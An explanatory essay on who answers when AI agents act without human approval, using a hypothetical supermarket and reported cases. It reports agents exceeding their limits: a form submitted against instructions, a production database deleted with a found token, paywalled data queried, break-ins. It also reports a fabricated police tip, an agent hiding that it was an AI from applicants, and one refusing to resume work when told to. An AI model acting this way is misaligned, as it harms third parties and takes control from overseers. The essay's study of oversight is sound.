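# Accountability when AI agents act in the world without human approval

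## What it means for an AI agent to act without approval

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, payment cards or robots. Unlike a chatbot that answers and stops, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes this loop in *Trustworthy agents* as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. No definition is generally agreed, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), but most share these basic features. A person sets the goal and the system works out how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the system's part "solution autonomy" and traces the unpredictability of agents to it.

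An AI agent acts without approval when no person has approved the particular act before it happens. This does not necessarily break any rule. The agent's owner may have given it access to a mailbox and a payment card so that nobody has to review each message or purchase. When such an act goes wrong, someone has to answer for it, but it is often unclear who.

### The shop

The following case is constructed; it did not happen. A supermarket runs an agent that monitors stock, directs two shelf robots and has access to the customer mailing list. One morning, before the manager arrives:

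1. A sensor in the dairy cabinet shows a temperature well above the limit. Ten minutes later a customer writes in to complain that yesterday's yoghurt tasted sour and made her sick. The employee on duty could have walked over to the cabinet and put a hand in it.
2. The agent links the two and infers that the whole batch is contaminated. A person could have asked whether one warm sensor and one sick customer support that, or could have phoned the supplier.
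3. The agent orders the robots to clear every pot of the brand into the back room. The robots could have waited for someone to press a button, or someone could have halted them midway.
4. The agent writes an apology that names the supplier as the source, and emails it to every customer on the list and to the local press. Somebody could have read it first. Once it has gone, all anyone can do is send another.

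By the time anyone checks, the shelf is empty and a journalist has called. Nobody yet knows whether anything was wrong with the yoghurt, and the case is useful only if that question stays open. The sensor may have failed, and the customer may have caught a bug from her children. The agent may also be right, in which case an hour's delay could have made more people ill.

If the same system had been a chatbot, its mistake would have been a sentence on the manager's screen. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, a study from the AI governance company Credo AI, Elsayed and Jones (2026) write that a language model needs a human to act on its output, while an agent can act by itself, even on misinformation.

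### The parties

The model developer trained the AI model and probably doesn't know this supermarket exists. The robot manufacturer built the machines, and a software integrator connected the model to the sensors, the robots and the mailing list. "Developer" covers any company that makes the model or the product built on it, and the manufacturer of any robot. The supermarket is the deployer, meaning the organisation or individual that puts an agent to work and gives it its powers. The employee on duty, the supplier and the customers are also involved.

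Sources name these roles differently. Reed and colleagues call the shop the "user" and the integrator the "deployer", while in the EU's AI Act the shop is the "deployer". IMDA notes that one firm can also fill several of these roles, for instance by building its own agent and running it.

What each party knows matters more than its label. In Reed and colleagues' account, the developer knows the model's limitations but not how anyone will use it. The integrator, often a smaller and less technically capable firm, adapts the model for the setting where harm occurs. The shop understands its own use best but may know nothing of flaws introduced earlier in the supply chain. No party knows everything relevant. In the supermarket, the integrator never asked the employee, who may be the only person who knows that the dairy sensor has been unreliable since the spring.

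### Cause, blame and repair

When people ask who is responsible for the empty shelf and the email, they are usually asking three questions, which can have different answers: who caused the problem, who deserves blame, and who has to pay or put it right.

Cause is the easiest to analyze. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it link by link and deliberately sets aside whether the outcome was good or bad. Its rule is that whatever receives an input is responsible for accepting it. The agent's software takes in the state of the world and passes a request to the language model. The model returns text and proposed tool instructions to the software, which is then responsible for accepting the proposal and activating the tools. In the shop, the sensor may have supplied a bad number and the model a bad inference, but the agent software accepted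 the inference and started the robots.

This is a good way to find the link that needs fixing, but it ends at a piece of software, which has no money and nothing to lose. In discussing a complaints system whose agent refunds the wrong person, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty has to move to somebody else.

People ordinarily blame someone who contributed to a harm only if that person knew of the risk, or should have known, and could have done something about it. Reed and colleagues describe regulation as also depending on knowledge and control, and argue that autonomous AI weakens both. Suppose the employee didn't know that the agent was writing an email, the manager had switched on the emailing feature months earlier, and the integrator had chosen how much evidence should count as contamination without knowing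 about the old sensor. Each of them contributed, but none of them did anything that looks very bad. This is usually called a responsibility gap, a claimed situation in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. It is not obvious that the gap is real here, since the manager chose to give the agent the whole mailing list.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to face a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for harm that another does on its behalf, as an employer does for an employee. So the shop could owe the supplier for a ruined week of trade even if everyone in the building behaved sensibly. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, imagine a largely autonomous surgical robot that removes a healthy organ by mistake, and they ask who is at fault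 and how the patient could recover damages. An insurer could pay that patient without settling who was at fault.

Even when it is clear why an agent acted, it can be unclear who is responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. The paper does not try to settle whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the person who made the request or the organisation that deployed the agent.

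Accountability is wider than liability. It is the duty to explain an act, put right its harm and bear the consequences. If the supermarket pays the supplier but refuses to explain how the email came to be sent, it has dealt with its liability but is still not fully accountable. Liability also applies only after the harm is done. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that the deployer, not the model, is the party to hold responsible, but objects that punishing the deployer afterwards does not explain what was supposed to restrain the system beforehand. The organisation has to build accountability into the deployment before the agent acts, which for the supermarket means deciding in advance where in the process to involve a person.

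### Where a person can stand

A person can approve each of an AI agent's acts before it happens, watch with the power to stop it, or review it afterwards. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) explains how these roles differ. The process produces nothing without the contribution of an approver, whom the literature calls a "human in the loop". With a watcher, or "human on the loop", the process runs by default, but the watcher can divert it.

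Whether an agent acts without approval depends on what happens when the person doesn't respond. If a manager is out at lunch, a gate that requires approval keeps the agent's apology in the drafts folder. With a switch that only lets the manager stop the agent, such as a cancel button on a phone showing "sending in five minutes", the apology goes out. An influential older scale of automation treats these arrangements as adjacent levels, with approval at level five and a time-limited veto at level six, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role differs in kind between them.

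Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is weaker oversight than it sounds, because it can only improve later decisions. Someone who reads the log on Friday can change the agent's thresholds or take away its mailing list, but can't unsend that week's email. Oversight happens before the fact if a person can step in before the act takes effect, however long the review takes. If an agent queues its emails overnight and none is sent until a manager has gone through the queue, the manager still has this kind of oversight.

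Baum and Laux add another kind of control, in which a person sets limits in advance and need not be present when the agent acts. The shop could let the robots move stock but never destroy it, and let the agent write to staff but not to customers. On their account, such limits differ from ordinary product design because the person can inspect how the agent behaves in use and revise the limits.

All of these arrangements apply to individual acts rather than to whole agents. A shop can require approval for emails, give the employee a stop button for the robots and check the stock counts once a week. IMDA similarly describes four levels of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or observes and may audit the record later.

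A person assigned to oversee an agent can still miss what matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error inside it, while an operator who sees every step may miss the important one among hundreds. For example, a manager who approves "respond to suspected contamination" has not read the sentence that names the supplier. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse, and IMDA warns that it is strongest where the system has been reliable in the past.

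An AI agent's overseer is often simply its user. Agents ask their users for approval as they work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites a stricter definition of oversight as a deliberate, explicitly assigned activity. An employee who is busy with other work and has not been told to monitor the agent does not meet this definition.

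Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few attempts to count how often a human is involved when an AI agent acts. It draws on about a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by software running on the company's models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though that wording leaves open what role the human had. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible; Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. The figures cover one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and the company's own model classified the calls. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

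### Why acts differ from advice

Reed and colleagues argue that an AI system's autonomy does not change who is responsible when the system only analyses and presents information, because a human makes the final decision, at least in theory. A manager can ignore a bad recommendation, but the supplier whose name went to the local paper had no chance to prevent that.

Reed and colleagues use "recipient" for someone who, like the supplier, experiences an AI's action without having had any part in producing it. The customers chose to shop there, though not really to deal with an agent, and the journalist chose neither. Zhu and Cai distinguish affected people from whoever delegated the work, and argue that they need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. Sign-off does not provide these channels, and a manager who approves the email consents only for the shop, not for the supplier.

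An act is reversible if somebody can undo its effects with little effort, such as moving stock to a back room. The robots' half of the story is more dramatic but probably easier to reverse, since staff can carry the pots back. If the back room is warm, though, the yoghurt will spoil in an hour or two, and carrying it back will no longer undo the harm. If a robot runs into a shopper on the way, the collision cannot be undone at all. Zhu and Cai note that restoring an earlier snapshot of software has no general physical counterpart.

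Agents are also gaining access to more equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed a common driver that lets them operate laboratory and manufacturing devices. In a review of the announcement, Zhu and Cai say they want such devices to have emergency stops that work independently of the model.

The email looks harmless by comparison, but it is harder to repair. IMDA lists sending communications among its examples of irreversible actions, along with permanently deleting data and making payments. A correction comes later, reaches only some of the people who read the original, and introduces the accusation to others who had missed it. If an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control", according to Zhu and Cai.

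One dispute is over who should be accountable. IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Reed and colleagues would keep the deployer primarily responsible, but they argue that holding any single party solely responsible makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. For the supplier, the question is whether it can claim only against the shop or also against the integrator and the model developer.

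The other dispute is over how much a person should approve in advance. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as saying, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight." Anthropic interprets its own data as showing that effective oversight does not require approving every action, so long as someone can intervene when it matters. People who manage these systems inside companies seem to want both. One practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that a human must validate any change to machinery settings, yet in their survey of 370 executives the most common demand, at 80.2%, was for automated safeguards that block an agent when it violates policy. If the supermarket had required the manager's approval for everything, the yoghurt would have stayed on the shelf until the manager came in, which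 may or may not have been safe, depending on what was in it.

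## What agents have done without approval

The closest real counterpart to the supermarket is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real settings, runs the shop as an experiment and has opened a café in Stockholm as a similar one. Other cases come from AI developers' own tests. In one, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a witness statement it had made up.

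### Luna's shop

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The lab wrote in its launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It monitors the shop through security cameras and uses email, phone and the card to run it. People do the physical work. When a reporter visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), attendants were greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

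Most of Luna's mistakes have cost Andon Labs some money and done little harm to anyone else. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. It chose a painter based in Afghanistan for the storefront. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. The shop has made sales but no profit, and Andon Labs says it never expected one. By giving an untested manager $100,000, the company more or less accepted such losses in advance, and it can stop them by taking back Luna's payment card.

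Customers are in a weaker position. In June two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy a pair of mugs at Andon Market. Customers there order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and no one had authorised the employee in the shop to take cash, a card or PayPal. The doctors then spent about two weeks on email, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could see the problem but had no power to fix it, whereas the employee on duty in the supermarket could at least have walked over to the dairy cabinet. The fault is in how Andon Market divides up its powers, and a better model would only make it show less often.

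Luna had fairly wide discretion in hiring. It advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless the applicant asked, so some of the people it rejected may never have learned that an AI had assessed them. Luna also left this out of the job advertisement, giving as its reason that disclosure "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Applicants presumably want to know a fact that would deter them from applying.

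In August 2026, people at Andon Labs dismissed a worker after reviewing a recommendation from Luna, an AI agent. Headlines attributed the dismissal to the AI. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no step under the contract. Andon Labs eventually intervened and told Luna to search its memory for its own rules, then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways.

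People raised the question of firing the employee, approved Luna's answer and carried it out. The owners told Luna to look up the attendance policy and then judge someone who had broken it three times out of four, and any manager given those instructions would probably have reached the same conclusion. On its own, Luna had let the problem continue. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss "would probably fire them much sooner".

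The Next Web's article goes further and claims that every important decision at the shop has followed a human prompt. This fits the dismissal, but it fits the hiring only if the original instruction to open a shop counts as the prompt. By that standard, anything an agent does would count as following a human prompt.

Responsibility for the staff is unusually clear because Andon Labs, not Luna, formally employs them and guarantees their pay and legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the lab's launch post: "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The lab added, "For now." A worker with a complaint about the dismissal would presumably bring it against the lab, as with any employer. The Next Web's writer doubts that an ordinary company would keep to this arrangement, and the doubt is reasonable. Andon Labs pays people to review the agent because finding its mistakes is the lab's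 business, while a retailer would be buying the agent to save on managers.

### The café in Stockholm

Mona, the agent in charge of the café, also made purchasing mistakes, such as ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and the lab again bore most of the loss. But Mona dealt with more people outside the experiment. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes two examples from Andon Labs' own account.

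After making a mistake in an order, Mona often sends the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. Somebody at the supplier has to open these, work out which order they refer to and decide whether the problem is urgent. Mona sends these emails without approval, as it did the original order.

The second case involved the police, who handle permits for outdoor seating in Sweden. Mona applied through an online service that did not require BankID, the electronic identification Swedes normally use. Mona attached a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision but eventually granted the permit. An official who had not agreed to take part in a test of AI managers had to examine and reject the drawing.

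Willison objects to wasting the time of people who never opted in, though he seems to find the eggs funny. He writes that it isn't ethical to run experiments that "affect real-world systems and steal time from people." He compares the café with an earlier project, AI Village, whose agents infuriated the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited thank-you emails as an "act of kindness." Willison considers the café worse because people can delete an unwanted email but have to sort out a mistaken order. He proposes keeping the experiment's human operators in the loop for outbound actions that affect other people.

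One could reply that suppliers deal with confused customers every day, and that the Stockholm police have surely seen bad sketches by humans. No single act here did much harm. Willison's remedy would also be expensive if taken literally, because nearly everything a café manager does affects somebody outside the café, and having a person approve all of it would amount to employing a human manager again.

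I think the better argument for his view is that Andon Labs took care to protect its employees, whose contracts do not depend on the agent, but gave no comparable safeguard to the suppliers and the permit office, who had even less say in the matter. A narrower rule would have covered the worst cases by requiring someone at the lab to read any message marked urgent, and any application to a public authority, before it was sent.

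### The murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Anthropic had set the model an automated task of inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and performing them. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reproduces the tip, in which the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and named the area around a street mentioned on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

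Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned submitting forms. These limits, set in advance, failed as such lists usually do, because whoever wrote them did not think of everything. A list of permitted acts would have been safer here. If the model had been allowed only to read pages and draft text, nobody would have needed to foresee that it might use a police tip line.

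Better wording might not have been enough. In a separate test, Anthropic told the same model to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form anyway, several times, because it expected another confirmation page to follow. Unlike software that blocks the submission, an instruction works only if the model correctly recognises when it applies.

The dates matter because they show who was in a position to notice. They come mostly from the police statement, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026):

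- 18 July, 11:27 p.m.: the tip arrives, and the website flags it as spam.
- 28 September: Anthropic discovers the tip, 72 days later, and ends the automated test.
- 7 October: Anthropic notifies the police.
- 8 October: the company and the police meet.
- 9 October: the police publish their statement, and Anthropic publishes its report.

Anthropic and the police give different dates for the notice. Anthropic says it notified the police on 8 October, after finishing a technical review (ITmedia, *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, 2026). The police say they learned of the false tip on Wednesday 7 October (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). Anthropic may be counting from the meeting. The delay of nine or ten days after the discovery matters more than the one-day discrepancy, because Anthropic presumably could not tell from its own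 records whether a detective was looking for the invented suspect. A short warning on 28 September would have let the police check, and the technical review could have followed.

The filter caught the tip, so no detective saw it. The police did not know it existed until Anthropic told them, and they then found it in the site's records. They have not explained why the filter caught it. If it had got through, investigators would have had a vague sighting from an anonymous witness, which is probably what many genuine tips look like.

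Before Andon Market, Andon Labs worked with Anthropic on an office shop run by an agent called Claudius, which tried to send a similar message. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* reports that Claudius closed the business after ten days without a sale, noticed that a $2 fee was still being charged, and wrote to the FBI's cybercrime division to report a financial crime. The development team, which monitored all outgoing messages, blocked it. When the team told Claudius to carry on as usual, it refused and replied that the matter was now one for law enforcement.

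Reading every message is feasible for one small shop. It is much harder for automated tests, since Anthropic runs each of its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times to catch rare behaviour. But the test in Philadelphia's case did not need real submissions for its stated purpose, so blocking them would have had little effect on the test.

Anthropic and the police disagree about how to describe what happened. Based on the transcript, the log of what the model wrote and did, Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says its view may change. The police object to an AI system presenting a fabrication as a statement from someone with knowledge of a homicide. Both descriptions can be true. The model's intent matters for retraining it, but a false lead would waste a detective's time whatever the intent.

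Here one company was both developer and deployer, so responsibility was not spread across a supply chain. Even so, it is unclear what the law could do. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) notes that in Pennsylvania it is generally a misdemeanour for "a person" to knowingly give false reports to law enforcement. The model is not a person, and no one at Anthropic seems to have known about the report when the model submitted it. Anthropic has explained the act, stopped the test and added a validation step for future tests. The main consequence so far has been criticism from the police, who called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

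### Visa applications and other forms

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases, including the tip. In another, Anthropic gave an unreleased research model a practice version of a government form to complete. Either the practice version failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model then went to the real website and submitted the real form.

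Anthropic did not name the agency. Separately, the State Department confirmed that an Anthropic model had sent it 20 visa applications, 19 in August and one in May. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Nobody broke into its systems. The two accounts may describe the same events, but neither Anthropic nor the department has publicly linked them.

News reports disagree about the year in which an Anthropic AI agent submitted 19 US visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from a partisan site, dates them to August 2025. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) dates them to August 2026. The applications went unreported for about fourteen months if the earlier date is right. If the later date is right, a model sent them after Anthropic had begun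 reviewing its transcripts for this sort of trouble and had publicly disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, needed data from a website that required users to accept its terms, and it used applications on the same site to accept them on its behalf. No person had read the terms, so it is unclear who, if anyone, had agreed to them. A further case happened outside any test, while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work. The model found that a state agency's public dashboard issues an access token to any visitor, and it used one to query a database that the agency charges for.

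Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks its task when it should stop. This fits the practice form and the database, but not the murder tip, where nothing blocked the model. Training a model to stop at obstacles would not obviously teach it to avoid putting example content on a homicide page.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also notified the agencies and briefed the White House, whose new Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The force's statement calls this process "not optional", but PJ Media observes that it specifies no penalty for a company that fails to report. The force also called the incidents fraudulent use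 of government systems, according to HuffPost Greece. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, which Anthropic denies finding.

### A place on a waiting list

In Australia, an agent removed a person from a gym's waiting list. According to The Next Web, it could do so because the API, the interface through which one program sends instructions to another, allowed it. The gym's software evidently accepted the request without checking whether the sender had the right to make it.

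The loss was small, but it fell on a stranger who had no part in the agent's task, just as the supplier had no part in the supermarket's email. An agent's owner can restrict what it does with the owner's mailbox and card, but whether it can cancel someone else's booking depends on how carefully a third party built its website. Many websites rely on few human visitors looking for a way to do this. The link-by-link analysis in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* would attribute part of the cause to the gym's software, though few people would conclude that the gym is the one to blame.

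### What gets into the record

The most systematic collection of cases is *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In June 2026 it held 44 incidents. It includes only incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each one for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence (METR, 2026). Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved some of both. In five of the 44, the agent did things that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

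This rule leaves out much of what went wrong in the cases above. Luna was trying to stock a bathroom and Mona was trying to correct an order, so neither acted against the wishes of Andon Labs in METR's sense. The supermarket's agent would not qualify either, since clearing suspect yoghurt and telling customers about it is roughly what its owner wanted. The catalogue serves its purpose of studying agents that defy their users, but it does not cover the harm agents do to other people while serving their users.

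The sources are also narrow. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often, because Anthropic may publish more. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. Claude Opus 4.7 also did part of the grading, and seven of the incidents involve that model.

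METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, and it concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it. That condition matters, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the murder tip even though it had the transcript and nothing suggests that Claude hid the tip.

Anthropic's own searches show that the incidents a company finds depend on what it decides to look for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, which found three break-ins at outside organisations. The scan missed a set of transcripts where internet access was also available. Staff came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481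 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and on 9 September the company reported that it had found nothing else as severe. The murder tip surfaced nineteen days later, once Anthropic had begun to look for less serious cases as well.

Outsiders sometimes notice what an agent has done before its developer does. *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile account from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, says the operator of a link-shortening service wrote to Anthropic after the company's models had used such services to get around a limit on web addresses. It also says the public learned that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May only when the Wall Street Journal called in September, and that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about its agent's breach of a Medicare statistics portal. Given the source, these dates deserve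 some caution. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, notes that Anthropic has not published a count of the incidents it found. It also quotes Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, as calling the disclosure insufficient and urging the company to look harder for causes.

Nobody can turn any of this into a rate without knowing how many acts went smoothly. There were four break-ins among 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the agents in them had no outside organisation to break into. Freedom Bunker also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but these were cybersecurity tests and reveal little about an agent that makes routine purchases. Anthropic earlier counted a million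 tool calls from actual use and estimated how many were irreversible, but not how many of those anyone regretted.

A single well-documented case can still show that something is possible. After the Philadelphia case, a company can no longer assume that a sensible-looking list of forbidden acts covers the ones that matter. Finding out how often such lists fail would take records of ordinary days. The supermarket's email would enter the public record only if the supplier complained loudly enough or the shop reported itself. If the yoghurt did turn out to be bad, nobody would record an incident, even though the agent would have acted on the same weak evidence and without approval.

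## The view that the deployer must answer

The simplest answer is that the supplier should claim against the supermarket. The supermarket chose to use an agent when it could have gone on paying somebody to watch the fridges. It decided what the agent could reach, including the mailing list. It keeps whatever it saves on wages, and it can switch the agent off. The integrator and the model developer fit only some of these descriptions.

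Another argument for this view concerns incentives. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of a liability bill, argues that firms facing liability for careless deployment have a direct financial reason to take precautions. The supermarket, unlike the model developer, could arrange for public apologies to stay in the drafts folder until somebody reads them, which would take a few minutes a month.

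The UK's consumer protection regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), holds this view without much qualification. It tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". This includes agents that a third party designed or provides, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026). Breaches of consumer law can bring fines of up to 10% of global turnover, according to Knights' *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*. Although the guidance is not binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, businesses must still comply with the consumer law behind it.

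*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* reaches much the same conclusion from its rule that the receiver is responsible for what it accepts, and assigns an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility for its agents". The supermarket could have rejected the integrator's product or accepted it without the emailing feature.

### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents* reports that he said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. He compared them to a hammer, and *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies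 About 'Rogue' AI* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, quotes him as saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." Others have since attributed the phrase "independent actors" to him, but it comes from the headline of an earlier version of the Reuters article.

It is less clear whom he holds responsible. Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents, while Townhall thought he meant everyone who designs, instructs or deploys them. In the Australian case OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so he didn't have to choose between the two.

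Ferguson's record suggests he would usually hold the user responsible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. According to Markus Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), Ferguson's position is that the maker of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is at fault only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will break the law with it. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025, when Ferguson was chair. By the same reasoning, he would presumably look first at the supermarket's responsibility.

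Ferguson also claimed that audit trails show these agents doing what people had told them to do, which is only partly right. In Anthropic's form-filling test, Claude Haiku 4.5 went against its instructions. Brinsa describes another case, which happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. A coding agent there hit a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the production database and its backups. This took about nine seconds and broke the company's written safety rules.

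But the agent never exceeded the access it had, as Brinsa points out, and software does not supply its own access. So Ferguson's conclusion can survive the exceptions to his factual claim. PocketOS had forbidden the deletion and also left within reach a token that made it possible. (The cloud platform, which never asked for a second confirmation, did not help.)

Ferguson made the remarks at a conference, and Brinsa is right that no rule, statute or court holding supports them, but they may still matter in practice. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*, an opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were in force.

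### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In the law of agency, an agent is a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. English law starts from a similar position. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group of lawyers, published a draft legal statement on AI harms. According to Ashurst, the draft says that AI has no separate legal personality.

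This takes two excuses away from the deployer. A firm can sometimes get out of a contract by showing that the human who made it had neither actual nor apparent authority. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee's wrong by showing that the employee was acting on private business. The supermarket can't use either excuse for its software, just as a driver can't use them for a car.

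Replacing staff with robots may also make a shop harder to sue, which seems wrong. If an employee carelessly pushes a trolley into a shopper, the shop is vicariously liable. The shopper has to show that the employee was careless and was acting within the scope of the job, but not that management did anything wrong. To decide whether the act was within that scope, American courts ask roughly whether the employee was doing assigned work, as opposed to an errand that served no purpose of the employer's. English courts ask whether the wrong was closely enough connected with what the employer had authorised. Both tests require a person who committed a wrong. If a robot hits the shopper and nobody was steering it, there is no such person, so she has to prove that the shop itself was careless.

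Courts could close this gap by treating the software like an employee. Under the scope test, clearing the shelves would clearly be part of the agent's job. The email probably would be too, since the shop had supplied the mailing list and the agent was trying to protect the shop's customers. The CMA already compares agents with employees, but it can do so easily because consumer law places the duty directly on the business.

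A deployer might also be liable under a non-delegable duty, which a party can have someone else perform but must still answer for. The usual example is an employer's duty to keep its staff safe. The UKJT published its final statement on 7 July 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the statement says more than the draft did about how such duties apply to AI. One could naturally argue that a firm that remains responsible when a contractor performs such a duty also remains responsible when an AI agent does.

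### Negligence and contract

Where no contract covers the harm, the claim is usually for negligence, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains. The claimant has to show that the deployer owed a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard and caused the harm by doing so. A deployer can be careless in setting up an agent, such as by giving it access that its task doesn't need, or in supervising it, such as by leaving it running after earlier mistakes.

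Ashurst notes that the "black box" nature of AI makes fault hard to establish. This is a smaller problem when the complaint is about how the deployer set up the agent. The supplier has to show that a careful shop would not have let the model's inference about contamination reach the local press without someone reading it first, but does not have to explain why the model made that inference.

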